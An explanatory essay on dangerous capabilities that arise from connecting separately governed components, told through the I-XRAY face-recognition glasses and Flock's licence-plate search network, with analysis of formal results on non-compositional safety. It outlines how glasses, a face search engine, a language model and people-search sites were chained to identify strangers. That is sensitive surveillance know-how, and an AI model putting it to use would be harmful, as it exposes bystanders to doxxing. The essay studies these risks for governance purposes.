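# Governing dangerous capabilities that arise when separately governed systems are connected

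## What it means for a capability to arise from a connection

An AI system can have an ability that none of the products inside it has alone. This happens when someone connects products that different organisations control, such as cameras, databases, language models, or software agents (AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps). Companies and regulators mostly examine these products one at a time, each under its own rules, so a dangerous ability that exists only in the combination may go unexamined. For example, I-XRAY, a pair of camera glasses that two Harvard students used in 2024 to identify strangers, combined products and services that were already on the market.

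### I-XRAY

The Star's *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn’t hard* (2024), reprinted from the New York Times, begins with Kashif Hoda, who was waiting for a train near Harvard Square when a student in thick-framed glasses asked him for directions. A few minutes later the student, AnhPhu Nguyen, came back and asked Hoda whether he was the person working on minority issues for Muslims in India. Hoda worked in biotechnology, but had once been a journalist and had written about marginalised communities there. He did not notice the small white light on the glasses that signals recording, and learned what had happened a month later, when a friend told him he was in a viral video.

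Nguyen had built the system with a fellow student, Caine Ardayfio. *I-XRAY* (Nguyen and Ardayfio, 2024), the document that accompanied their video, listed five technologies. Ray-Ban Meta glasses supplied the video. PimEyes, a face search engine, found web pages showing the same face. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, inferred a name and occupation from the text of those pages. FastPeopleSearch, a people-search site, turned the name into a home address, a phone number and a list of relatives. Another service took the phone number and returned two digits of a Social Security number. The students wrote code to connect these technologies. They never released the code, and they have removed the list of technologies from the current version of the document.

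"All the tools were there," Nguyen told the Times. "We just had the idea to combine them together." The coding took four days, and according to Henkel and Kremer (2024), in *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*, deciding whether to publish the video took a month.

The system was slower and less reliable than it looked in the video. The students said a search took about a minute and a half and worked on roughly a third of the people they tried. PC Gamer, in *Harvard students make utterly dystopic smart glasses that can instantly dox anyone*, pointed out that even in the footage, the system mistook one student for their twin and gave another the wrong name.

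### The vocabulary

A *component*, such as any of those the students joined, is a product, dataset, model or service that one organisation controls and that someone can connect to others. A *connection* is any link that lets one component use another's data, outputs or permissions. A *pipeline* is a group of connected components that together perform a task, and a *composed capability* is something a pipeline can do that none of its components can do alone.

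*Providers* are the organisations that supply components, which here include Meta, PimEyes and FastPeopleSearch. The *integrator* is the person or organisation that connects the components, and the *deployer* is the one that uses the assembled system on people or in its operations. Nguyen and Ardayfio filled both of these roles. In a police force or a bank, a contractor might connect the components for a client that then uses the system.

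A claim that a capability is composed, meaning that no component has it alone, has to specify the task, including how much time and human effort the task allows. PimEyes by itself leads from a face to web pages, and a patient person could read those pages, find a name and look it up. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone dismissed the company's role on the ground that the students' method "would work with any camera, phone or recording device", and the students likewise wrote that I-XRAY would be just as dangerous if smart glasses did not exist. If the task is to find out who is in a photograph, PimEyes and an hour of reading come close to it, and the pipeline mostly saves labour. If the task is to get a stranger's home address while standing in front of them, without their noticing and without doing any of the searching, no component comes close. The glasses made the camera inconspicuous, and the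 model replaced the human reader.

### What each provider could check

Meta controls the glasses. Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams* reported that Meta, when asked about I-XRAY, pointed to terms that made the wearer responsible for obeying the law and getting any consent that recording or biometric law requires. Meta gives much the same answer in a 2026 question-and-answer sheet for shop staff, and adds that once a user shares footage with a third-party product, that product's policies apply. The video for I-XRAY left the glasses as an Instagram livestream, so Meta could have seen an account streaming a street scene, but the face matching happened elsewhere.

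Meta has since released a toolkit, described in *Build Apps that See, Hear, and Respond*, that passes the glasses' camera and audio feeds to other companies' apps. Under its developer terms of October 2025, Meta must approve an app's integration before general release, may re-examine it at least once a year, and can demand a list of the developer's service providers and their subcontractors. Its acceptable use policy of September 2026 also bars developers from using the sensors to identify people by face or voice without prior approval, which would rule out I-XRAY. But the approval process applies only to developers who use the toolkit. An integrator who takes video from an ordinary livestream, or from another maker's camera, does not have to submit anything to Meta.

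PimEyes belongs to Giorgi Gobronidze, a Georgian security scholar. Its terms strictly prohibit searches for other people, according to a passage that US senator Marsha Blackburn quoted in a letter to the company (Blackburn, 2025). The rule covers this case exactly, but compliance is hard to check. In netzpolitik.org's interview *The user is the stalker, not the search engine* (2022), Gobronidze said his company can see billing details, the number of searches, and the pictures that customers upload. Someone who runs 1,200 searches in a day is probably sharing an account, and a man who uploads pictures of ten different women in a day is probably stalking them. But when the interviewer asked how PimEyes would know whether a customer had permission to search for three friends, Gobronidze answered, "We don't know this and we don't check it." He said verifying identities would mean collecting far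 more personal data than a photograph. That is a fair point, but the rule still depends on customers' honesty. PimEyes did remove the students' access, because they had uploaded photos of people without consent.

Nguyen and Ardayfio did not say which language model they used. Whoever ran it would have received text from web pages and a request to pick out a name and an occupation. A recruiter or librarian might make the same request. Anthropic, one of the model developers that set rules in this area, forbids customers from using its Claude agents with facial recognition websites or to compile profiles of people based on sensitive characteristics. But I-XRAY ran the face search before it used the model, so the text the model received may have contained no sign of a face.

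According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, FastPeopleSearch compiles its profiles from public records, social media and data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal data, usually without dealing directly with the people described). ProPrivacy notes that customers should not use the site's data for decisions about credit, employment, insurance or housing, because the site is not a consumer reporting agency under US credit-reporting law. That limit is hard to police, and it does not cover someone who looks up a stranger from a railway platform, because they are making none of those decisions. The site receives a name, and the last service on the students' list received a phone number, which is one step further from the face.

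Meta had the video, PimEyes had a face, the model's developer had some text and FastPeopleSearch had a name. Identifying a passer-by meant connecting these pieces, and only the students had all of them. Responsibility was similarly scattered. Nguyen told a Harvard class that he and Ardayfio had broken some companies' terms of service but not the law. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the Times that Massachusetts does not prohibit identifying people with facial recognition, though it does forbid recording conversations without consent, even in public.

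A capability is easier to find and remove when one company holds all of it. In June 2026 researchers found code in the companion app for Meta's glasses that could turn images of faces into biometric signatures and recognise people by them. EFF, a digital rights group, confirmed the finding by analysing the app, and reported that Meta removed nearly all of the code less than 48 hours after WIRED published the story. Nobody can delete I-XRAY in that way. PimEyes can close an account, but the students also named a second face search engine, FaceCheck.id, that does similar work.

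### Opting out

As a remedy, the students advised people to remove their data from the component systems, starting with their faces on PimEyes and FaceCheck.id and then their records on people-search sites. Nobody can withdraw a leaked Social Security number, so for that they advised freezing one's credit and adding a second login step to important accounts.

There is a little evidence that opting out works. According to LISNews' *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds*, I-XRAY failed on Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, because he had opted out of PimEyes. Removing him from one component was enough to make the whole system fail on him. But this is a single case, and there are considerable obstacles to opting out. PimEyes asks people who want to opt out to upload a government identity document, which Blackburn complained about. FastPeopleSearch updates its data automatically,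 so a record may reappear after it is removed, and the students' document now mentions reports that some users cannot remove themselves at all. Privacy experts told Henkel and Kremer they doubted that anyone can disappear completely from such search engines. The students insist that people can, but conceded that new engines with no opt-out could replace the current ones. Ardayfio and Nguyen removed their own home addresses from the broker sites but did not try to make their faces unsearchable.

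### The kinds of component review

A *component review* is any check limited to one component. The common kinds are these:

- In a *model evaluation*, testers give an AI model tasks or hostile prompts to find out what it can do and how it fails.
- In a *privacy impact assessment*, an organisation sets out what personal data a product or project will use, for what purpose, and how it will reduce the risk to the people described.
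- In a *vendor security review*, a customer checks whether a supplier can protect the data and systems it will handle.
- In a *platform review*, such as Meta's for its glasses, a company decides whether an outside developer's software may use its device or service.
- In *usage monitoring*, a provider searches its own accounts and logs for breaches of its terms, as PimEyes does with search counts.

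Lack of access limits these reviews more than lack of imagination does. Anyone at PimEyes could guess that a customer might look up a name on a people-search site, but the company could not measure how well that works with a given model and site, or watch it happen.

### Three ways a connected system does harm

Discussions of AI failures often don't distinguish between a defective component, a fault that spreads, and a harmful combination of working components. I-XRAY illustrates all three.

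A component is defective when it does not perform its own function correctly, as when a face search wrongly returns pages about somebody's twin. Component reviews are well suited to this problem, since the provider could discover the weakness by testing the search on pairs of twins.

Now suppose the program passes the twin's name along. FastPeopleSearch returns an accurate address for the twin, and the wearer takes it for the address of the person in front of him. The people-search site has worked correctly on a bad input. This kind of fault spreads through a chain of components, so to catch it a reviewer has to trace the error along the chain and ask whether any later component would stop it.

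The glasses identified Hoda correctly. The search found accurate pages about him, so Nguyen could greet him as a reader of his work. Here the system can do harm because it works, which undermines the usual remedies. Greater accuracy would fix the mistaken twin and the misdirected address, but it would also let the glasses identify more than a third of strangers. A tester has no malfunction to look for, because each output on its own is what the provider advertises. Existing reviews handle this case worst, and one can formally prove that components that are each safe alone may be unsafe together.

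The ability behind this harm was available to anyone with four days to spare, whatever their intentions, and "misuse" describes only what a user did with it. OECD's *Harvard Students Demonstrate Privacy Risks of AI-Powered Smart Glasses*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the harm to "misuse of an AI system". Gobronidze blamed the user more pointedly when he compared PimEyes to a gun and said the guilt lies with whoever fires it. He is right that somebody chose to connect the components, but calling the result misuse gives a provider little to act on when the part that reaches its own servers looks ordinary.

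### Three kinds of connection

Components can connect through shared data, software calls, or a user who carries results from one service to another. The type of connection matters to anyone who later investigates what happened.

When organisations share data, one copies or buys records from another and stores them. FastPeopleSearch relies on such connections, made long before anyone types in a name. Evidence of such a connection includes the copy, contracts, invoices and sometimes a misspelling that appears in both databases. The original holder may have a record of the sale or download, but usually has no record of the searches people later run on the copy. Shared data also helps explain why opt-outs don't last. Deleting a record from one database doesn't delete it from that database's sources, so the next update can bring it back.

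A software call is a request that one program sends to another over a network. It can leave a log entry on both sides, recording the time, the account and perhaps the content of the request. Someone with both sets of logs could match the entries and reconstruct the pipeline step by step. But different companies hold the logs, and they have commercial and privacy reasons not to combine them. An official software link such as Meta's toolkit helps the provider because the developer must register, so the provider knows which organisation is responsible for the requests.

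A connection between systems leaves the least evidence when a user makes it by hand, reading a result on one screen and typing it into another. In 2025, Senator Blackburn wrote, activists around Dominick Skinner used PimEyes to identify at least 20 US immigration officers. The group did not publish addresses, but Skinner acknowledged that a name is enough to find more about a person online. If a reader of the list then looks up one of those names on a people-search site, the site records an ordinary query and PimEyes records nothing. The link between the two exists only in the reader's memory or browser history. PimEyes told Blackburn that its users agree to search only for themselves and that the larger risk to officers came from information already public. In her reply, Blackburn (2025) called such platforms "vital links in the chain of potential harm" and asked how the company verifies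 or audits users' promise to search only for themselves.

An integrator can often replace one kind of connection with another and keep the capability. Skinner's group and its readers could go from face to name to personal details by hand, while I-XRAY did the same steps in software. An investigator who looked only for software calls between PimEyes and a people-search site might find a pipeline like I-XRAY but would miss the manual process used by Skinner's group and its readers.

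## Why safe components can form an unsafe system

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short mathematical proof that components can each be safe and still be unsafe together. The proof is correct, and it is part of a model of AI systems assembled from many tools. The model precisely describes pipelines like I-XRAY. But several of the paper's other claims are wrong, including one about a list intended for auditors.

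### The model

The model represents each capability as a point. Individual components supply some capabilities, such as searching for a face. Others, such as finding a stranger's name, appear only when components work together. Each rule links one or more input points to one or more output points, and it adds the outputs only when all the inputs are present. Once a point is present, it stays.

The *closure* of a set of points A, written cl(A), is everything A can lead to. You get it by starting with A and repeatedly adding the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all in the set, until nothing new appears. The model's user also names some forbidden points, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

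Suppose there are three points, u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u1 and u2 together produce f. The rule needs both u1 and u2, so cl({u1}) is just {u1} and cl({u2}) is just {u2}. Both sets are safe. But cl({u1, u2}) is {u1, u2, f}, which contains the forbidden point, so the union of the two safe sets is unsafe.

The proof depends on the rule having two inputs. If every rule had only one, anything reachable from two sets together would already be reachable from one of them, so combining safe sets would always be safe. Reviewers who draw a system as boxes and arrows can miss the second input. An arrow from a camera to a face search shows where data goes, but not that the next step also needs input from another source.

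The more inputs a rule has, the more ways they can be split. *Safety as Computation* (2026), a later paper that builds on the model, notes that a rule with k inputs and a forbidden output creates at least 2^(k−1) − 1 pairs of sets that are each safe alone but unsafe when combined. For example, the inputs of a five-input rule can be divided between two companies in 15 ways so that both would pass a review.

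### A surveillance example

A simplified I-XRAY fits the model well. Take four components: glasses with a camera, a face search engine, a language model and a people-search site. There are three rules:

- Search: a camera and a face search produce web pages about a passer-by.
- Reading: web pages and a language model produce a name.
- Lookup: a name and a people-search site produce a home address, which is the forbidden point.

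Spera's algorithm starts a counter for each rule at the number of points the rule needs as inputs. It takes available points from a queue one at a time and subtracts one from the counter of every rule that uses that point. When a counter reaches zero, the rule fires and the algorithm adds its output to the queue.

| Point taken up | Search | Reading | Lookup | New point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
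| Camera | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| Face search | 0 | 2 | 2 | Web pages |
| Language model | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| People-search site | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Web pages | 0 | 0 | 1 | Name |
| Name | 0 | 0 | 0 | Home address |

Each point joins the queue at most once, and each counter falls at most once per input. With n points and m rules of at most k inputs each, the procedure therefore takes roughly n + mk steps, which a computer can do quickly even with thousands of components. If any one of the four components is missing, the address cannot be reached.

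Real pipelines are less certain than this, and I-XRAY itself often failed. In an extension of the model, each rule has a probability of firing, and a set counts as safe if the chance of reaching a forbidden point stays under some limit. The main result still holds, because a regulator who tolerated a 10% chance of identifying a passer-by would approve each component, since none could identify anyone alone, but would object to the pipeline.

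### Minimal unsafe sets

The four components form a *minimal unsafe set*, meaning that together they enable a forbidden capability, but no three of them do. Each substitute for a component creates more such sets. Swapping PimEyes for FaceCheck.id gives a second set, and a patient human reader could replace the language model in either one, which brings the number to four. Making the pipeline impossible requires removing at least one component from every set. Closing PimEyes would break only two of the four, while closing every people-search site would break them all.

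Minimal unsafe sets can also be used to test a coalition, a group of organisations that could pool their components. The coalition is unsafe if and only if its pool contains a minimal unsafe set. Adding components never removes a capability, so any pool that contains such a set is unsafe. Conversely, any unsafe pool can be reduced to a minimal unsafe set by discarding components one at a time while keeping the pool unsafe. Running the closure algorithm once on the whole pool also determines whether it is unsafe, but the minimal unsafe sets show which components to remove.

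If a regulator approves components one at a time and wants every combination of approved components to be safe, it has to refuse at least one member of every minimal unsafe set, even if that member looks harmless alone. In the example, it would have to refuse wearable cameras, all face search engines or all people-search sites. Refusing language models would not be enough, because a person can do the reading instead.

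Finding all the minimal unsafe sets is hard, but not for the reason Spera gives. The closure algorithm can check whether a given set is minimal and unsafe in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One run tests whether the set is unsafe, and one more run for each member, with that member left out, tests whether it is minimal. A set of four therefore needs five runs. Spera claims that this check is coNP-complete, which would make it one of a class of problems with no known polynomial-time method. If that were true, the method above would prove that P equals NP, which is a major open question in computer science.

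The main difficulty is that there can be so many minimal unsafe sets. If each of the four functions in the example had ten interchangeable suppliers, the 40 components would form 10,000 minimal unsafe sets. With ten functions and ten suppliers for each, 100 components would form ten billion. Finding just the smallest unsafe set is also hard in general, because one case of it is the NP-hard problem of choosing the fewest items that include at least one member of every set on a list.

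### Mistakes in the paper

Spera also claims that additions have diminishing returns, so that a component adds no more new capabilities to a large set than to a smaller set within it. The paper's own three-point example contradicts this. Adding either u1 or u2 to an empty set yields one capability, the component itself, but adding both yields three. So u2 adds one capability to an empty set but two to a set that already contains u1. The paper's proof cites a textbook theorem as though it covered every system of this kind, but the example shows that it does not.

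The paper uses diminishing returns to derive a guarantee that someone who picks the most useful component at each step will get at least 63% of the best possible result. That guarantee also fails. Suppose there is room for two additions. Some tools unlock two capabilities each, while another two unlock one capability each and 100 more when combined. Picking the best single tool twice yields four capabilities, whereas picking the pair yields 102. A regulator who trusted diminishing returns would make a similar mistake by worrying less about each new component as the market filled up. For example, a people-search site adds little to a camera until another component supplies a name.

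Measurements of real agents don't support diminishing returns either. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) scored 32 combinations of agent components on 100 tasks and compared what each component added to smaller and larger sets. In 183 of 325 comparisons (56%), the component helped more in the larger set. That could be chance, but a ratio that should be at least 1 under diminishing returns had a median of 0.52, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.71. In 18 of the 20 largest violations, a component that lowered performance in the smaller set raised it in the larger one. These scores measure success at tasks, so they aren't direct evidence about danger.

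Another mistake affects the paper's main practical proposal, an audit list called the safe audit surface. For a given set of components, the list contains the capabilities that already emerge from joint rules, the "near misses" that would each complete a rule missing exactly one input, and single additions ranked by how much each would unlock. Spera claims that every capability one could safely acquire is either on the list or reachable from something on it.

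On its own, the people-search site lacks both the camera and the face search, so the search rule is missing two inputs and contributes no near miss. The ranking may not help, because it measures what each component would add alone. A camera adds only itself, so it could fall below the cut-off in a long inventory. The list can therefore miss the ability to find web pages about a passer-by, which is two components away. By design, the list also omits near misses that would lead straight to something forbidden. For the people-search site, this excludes the name, which a safety auditor would particularly want to see.

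The paper's second version adds a "first-step lemma" to support the claim, but the lemma fails in the same case, when two inputs are missing. That version also keeps the claim of diminishing returns, and *Safety as Computation* repeats that claim. The three-point proof doesn't depend on the lemma or on diminishing returns.

### How common joint dependencies are

Spera also looked for joint dependencies in 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks (ToolBench and TaskBench). In 42.6% of the records (95% interval 39.4 to 45.8), at least one step needed two or more earlier results. The share was about 47% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

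TaskBench comes with diagrams of which tool depends on which, and people have checked its labels for joint dependencies. For ToolBench, Spera extracted the dependencies from the records but doesn't describe how. The source of the data is also unclear. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), a follow-up from the same month, attributes the same 42.6% to a telecoms deployment with 12 capabilities. The original paper also briefly mentions a telecoms deployment, but the section it refers to describes only the benchmarks. Until this is resolved, the figure deserves little weight.

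Even a reliable figure would count mostly harmless dependencies, such as the paper's example of a travel agent program that needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight. Rules with several inputs are common, but the records don't show how many of them lead to harm.

Spera also reports that a conventional workflow planner acted before all the inputs were ready in 38.2% of the cases with joint dependencies, while a planner based on the new model never did. However, the study defined an error as a step that the new model would have held back, so a planner that followed the model was certain to make none.

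### Older results in security and fairness

The original paper presents its theorem as the first formal proof of the effect for combinations of capabilities. Spera makes a more modest claim in the follow-up, acknowledging that the link between conjunctive rules and classical logic is old and writing that "Any system with conjunctive rules will exhibit non-compositional safety."

Computer security researchers met a related problem in the 1980s, while working on systems that hold secrets for some users and must hide them from others. One standard they used was *non-interference*, which requires that nothing the cleared users do affects what the others see. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, asked whether systems that meet such standards still meet them when joined. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson,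 2026) summarises McCullough's result as showing that connecting two systems that both count as secure can produce a system that does not.

In a standard example, two machines send each other secret messages at random. At an agreed moment, each publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Either announcement alone reveals nothing, because the machine's own random messages could have made the total odd or even. Now suppose the first machine also receives secret messages from outside. Both machines count the messages between them, but only the first counts the outside messages. If one announces "odd" and the other "even", the public learns that at least one message came from outside.

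Security researchers found two ways around the problem. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described *restrictiveness*, a stricter property that a connected system has whenever all its components have it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved a conjecture of McCullough's that connected systems preserve non-interference as long as there is no feedback, meaning that no output returns to the system that produced it. They also gave a method for connecting systems safely when there is feedback.

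A ban on feedback would not stop I-XRAY, because its information flows only one way, from a face to an address. A stricter standard for components could work, but in Spera's model that means excluding at least one component from each minimal unsafe set. Engineers could build restrictiveness into a system, but better engineering cannot make a face search engine meet the equivalent requirement, because the pipeline relies on the engine's ordinary function.

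In *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento found a comparable failure in automated decisions about people. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar chances, and they showed that decision systems that each meet this standard can violate it when combined.

Suppose the standard lets two similar applicants' chances with any one employer differ by at most ten percentage points. Five employers, deciding independently, each give the first applicant a 10% chance and the second none. Every employer complies, but the first applicant has a 41% chance of at least one offer and the second has none. The harm builds up gradually here, whereas in Spera's basic model it appears all at once when the last input arrives.

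### The cost of testing combinations

Someone who already has the rules can compute a closure quickly. Anyone else has to discover the rules by testing combinations of components. Fifty components form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. At an hour per test, the pairs would take one person about 31 forty-hour weeks, and the triples more than nine years. The simplified I-XRAY has four components, and fifty components form 230,300 sets of that size. A fifty-first component would add another 50 pairs and 1,225 triples.

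Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, tested updates to the memory, instructions and tools of AI agents. They discarded updates that were unsafe or unhelpful alone, and found that 43 of the remaining 1,411 pairs were unsafe together. In one illustration, one update puts Bob on the list of people who may see bank accounts, and another adds a bank account. Bob gets access to the account only if both updates are in place. Testing only pairs would save a lot of work but would still miss some failures.

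Zhang and colleagues then examined 716 groups of three in which every update and every pair had passed, and 18 of these were still unsafe. Pairs failed at very different rates, 14% on a banking benchmark and 1.5% in the largest collection. These figures depend on which components and tasks were chosen, so they do not show how common dangerous combinations are in general. All the updates were also in a single agent, where the researchers could switch each one on and off. To do the same with PimEyes and a people-search site, an outside tester would need both companies to cooperate.

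### What a regulator would need to know

To run the closure algorithm, a regulator would need full lists of the components that somebody might connect and of their joint effects. Reviewing products one at a time produces neither list. The students who built I-XRAY had both, at least for their own pipeline.

Joint effects are harder to list than components. Spera proposes learning them from records of past sessions, and estimates that about 6,600 records would be enough for a system with 12 capabilities and rules of at most two inputs. That estimate is wrong because the calculation uses 288 where the paper's formula has 12 to the fourth power, which is 20,736. The corrected figure is about 415,000 records, though Spera notes that the formula is not tight, so fewer may be enough. A more basic problem is that the method learns a rule only from sessions in which the rule has fired, so it would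 discover a dangerous combination only after somebody had used it. It also needs records of everything active in a session, and when a pipeline crosses several companies, each company has only its own part of those records.

A regulator also cannot always work out the effects from the software itself. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can predict, for every AI agent that can run programs, whether it will run one equivalent to a given dangerous program. If memory and running time are limited, the question is computable but PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard in the worst case as NP-complete problems. These results cover all possible agents, and a particular agent may be much easier to check, but they rule out a general tool that can work out the list of rules from any agent's code.

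Somebody must also decide what is forbidden. Franco and Gershenson deliberately leave danger undefined, because two people may agree that a program is safe if it harms neither of them, even though it harms a third. The passer-by is like that third person, since the wearer of the glasses and the companies that supply the components can all be content with the result.

Even with all these lists, the original model assumes that one party can see the whole system. In the follow-up, Spera says the earlier paper did not address systems whose capabilities are too spread out for anyone to see in full, and suggests methods for distributed databases as a starting point. Those methods would spread the calculation across organisations, but each organisation would still have to disclose what its component can do and which others it connects to.

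## How licence plate cameras become a national search network

Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, sells licence plate cameras to police departments and lets the departments search one another's records. One town's cameras can show when a car passed a few street corners, but a search of thousands of towns' cameras can follow the car across the country. Each town's camera network is a component, and a connection between two of them is a setting in Flock's software. These connections are easier to study than those behind I-XRAY because Flock logs the searches. In 2025 researchers in Washington state obtained some of the logs, and several police departments learned from them that the US Border Patrol had been searching their cameras.

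### From a passing car to a search result

Flock cameras in Renton, a city near Seattle, photograph every passing vehicle. Software turns each picture into text, which Flock stores in a central database with the time and place. According to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), the University of Washington Center for Human Rights study based on the logs, police can then search by plate number, by make and colour, or by details such as a roof rack or a broken window. The software can reportedly also list cars that visited several places of interest or that often appear near each other.

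The system can send an alert without anyone running a search, because it checks each plate at the moment of capture against "hotlists" of vehicles that police are looking for or want to watch in real time (Maass, 2026, *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*).

Renton's police can keep their licence plate records private, share them with chosen agencies one at a time, or open them to searches by law enforcement across the state, within a certain distance, or nationwide. The nationwide option, called National Lookup, is a single tick box. According to RANGE Media, a Spokane news outlet, ticking it lets organisations across the country search a department's cameras without the department approving each one. Shops and neighbourhood associations also have Flock cameras and can share their records with the police, though Flock says these private customers cannot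 search police data.

An officer in another state who wants to find the car enters its plate number or description, a time range and a reason. The search runs across every network open to that officer, and Flock logs it. Each department can get two monthly reports from the log. The *Organization Audit* lists searches by the department's own officers, and the *Network Audit* lists searches of its cameras by outsiders. Both reports record the searcher, their agency, the plate, the stated reason, any case number, and the number of networks searched.

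Licence plate cameras show where a car is, but finding a particular person also requires a record of which car is theirs. Washington's Department of Licensing has a database that links plates to registered owners. In July 2025 a reporter at King 5, a Seattle television station, found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and other federal agencies had searched it thousands of times, which led to immigration arrests. The department says it has since suspended 14 federal agencies' access.

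Flock had about 80,000 cameras at the time of the Washington study. By August 2026 it had more than 120,000, which recorded 20 billion plate scans a month, and about 7,000 law enforcement agencies used its system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026).

### The Washington study

Washington state's Keep Washington Working Act bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement. In July 2025 the researchers sent public records requests to 48 law enforcement agencies that use Flock, asking for both audits and a list of the organisations each agency shared with. The study reports in one place that 31 agencies supplied records and in another that 35 did, and its appendix lists 31. The researchers compared the sharing lists with the logs of outside searches and found three routes into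 Washington's data.

At least eight agencies, including the Benton County Sheriff's Office and the police in Yakima and Auburn, put the Border Patrol on their sharing lists at some point in 2025. This direct sharing was called the *front door*.

A *back door* search was one by an organisation that the agency had not explicitly authorised. The Border Patrol appeared in the logs of at least ten police departments, including Renton's, that did not have it on their lists of authorised organisations. Its searches ran from at least 9 May to 24 August 2025. Some of the stated reasons, such as "narcotics trafficking", suggested criminal cases, while others were "immigration" or "targeting".

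The *side door* was a search that a local officer ran for somebody else. On 23 May 2025, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE". This was the only clear case the researchers found of a Washington agency searching on ICE's behalf. Other searches were more ambiguous, such as those that police in Kent labelled "HSI assist". HSI is Homeland Security Investigations, which used to work mainly on crimes such as trafficking but has reportedly moved about 90% of its investigators to deportation work. Police in other states gave reasons such as "ICE" and "criminal alien" for thousands of searches that appear in the logs of 19 Washington agencies.

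On 9 May 2025 an officer at the Johnson County Sheriff's Office in Texas searched Flock's networks nationwide for a woman who had self-administered an abortion. The search included cameras in two Washington cities, Prosser and Yakima, and Prosser's log records the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Washington law treats abortion as a fundamental right, but nobody in either city had to approve the search. Reporters later found that the Texas authorities had considered charging the woman.

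Many of the Border Patrol's searches covered thousands of networks at once, and each of those searches left an entry in the log of every department it reached, whether or not the car was ever there. Thousands of entries in Renton's log therefore do not mean that agents were looking for thousands of Renton drivers.

The sharing lists turned out to be a poor guide to who was searching, as these six agencies from the study's appendix show:

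| Agency | Outside organisations on sharing list | Period of log (2025 unless stated) | Border Patrol searches | Other immigration-related searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renton | No | January to August | Yes | Yes |
| Prosser | No | December 2024 to May | Yes | Yes |
| Lynnwood | No | July to mid-August | No | Yes |
| Mount Vernon | No | January to July | No | No |
| Olympia | No | January to July | No | No |
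| Kittitas County | Yes | July | No | No |

On paper, Renton and Prosser were as closed to other states as Mount Vernon and Olympia. The study says the three agencies with no immigration-related searches appear to have allowed access only to Washington agencies. But its table shows outside organisations on Kittitas County's list, and the finding of no immigration-related searches there is based on a single month.

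### What the logs leave out

The logs record searches but not results, so the researchers could not tell how often a search found a car or whether an arrest followed. The Organization Audit also gives the number of networks searched without naming them. Renton's police had a list of 91 organisations that shared data with them, but their searches covered as many as 6,511 networks. The log does not show whether the other 6,400 or so belonged to police forces or to shops.

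Officers type the stated reason themselves. If the user in Yakima County had typed "investigation", as many officers do, the researchers could not have recognised the search as one made for ICE. Their count of side-door searches is therefore a minimum, and it depends on how candid officers were. According to a blog the study cites, federal agents emailed police mailing lists in western Washington in June 2025 asking officers to run searches for them, and several did. Flock's log of such a search would contain the officer's name, but neither the agent's email nor the officer's reply with the result.

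The study also could not establish how the Border Patrol got into the ten networks. The departments may have ticked the National Lookup box, as reportedly happened in Syracuse, New York. Or Flock may have given the Border Patrol access to the whole system, as the news site 404 Media concluded. The records did not show whether any Washington department had ticked the box.

A third possibility is that some departments accepted a direct sharing request and later withdrew it. A sharing list covers only one point in time, and Yakima's changed within months. One of Yakima's reports shows sharing with the Border Patrol starting on 19 May 2025, while a list from 30 August doesn't mention the Border Patrol. A researcher who had only the August list might have counted Yakima among the back-door cities.

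Few departments had looked at their logs. Sedro-Woolley refused the researchers' request, saying that no records existed because it had never run the reports. Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila withheld the logs of outside searches, arguing that these were not public records because their staff had never reviewed them. According to Government Technology, police officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood told reporters that they had not known about the Border Patrol's access until the researchers notified them. Auburn and Lakewood had the Border Patrol on their own sharing lists, so the people in charge may not have known even about access their own departments had granted.

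Once Auburn knew, it acted quickly. Dailyfly's *Auburn police turn off federal use of Flock camera system* reported that the city had switched off National Lookup and begun monthly reviews. (The same article said the Border Patrol had searched data from more than 30 Washington agencies. The study's figure was at least 17.)

### Flock's position

Flock's founder and chief executive, Garrett Langley, set out the company's view of responsibility in June 2025, after the first reports of searches for ICE. "It is a local decision," he wrote. "Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." Flock Safety's *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), published the day after the Washington study, likewise said that every customer has complete control over sharing, and that Flock never shares data without a customer's knowledge or permission. Flock also said that the researchers had not contacted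 it, that it had removed federal agencies from National Lookup months earlier, and that it had introduced filters to block searches on immigration or reproductive healthcare where state law forbids them. It said it knew of no credible case of its technology being used to prosecute a woman over reproductive healthcare. That is compatible with the Texas case, since considering charges is not the same as prosecuting.

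The removal of federal agencies from National Lookup implies that they had been in it, which makes the tick box a likelier explanation for the back door. But a department that ticked the box to share with police elsewhere may not have realised that this included the Border Patrol, and Renton's police say they did not know. Flock had also run a pilot programme with Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency. The pilot became public only when Colorado journalists found the searches in August 2025. Flock then admitted that it had "communicated poorly" and "inadvertently provided inaccurate information".

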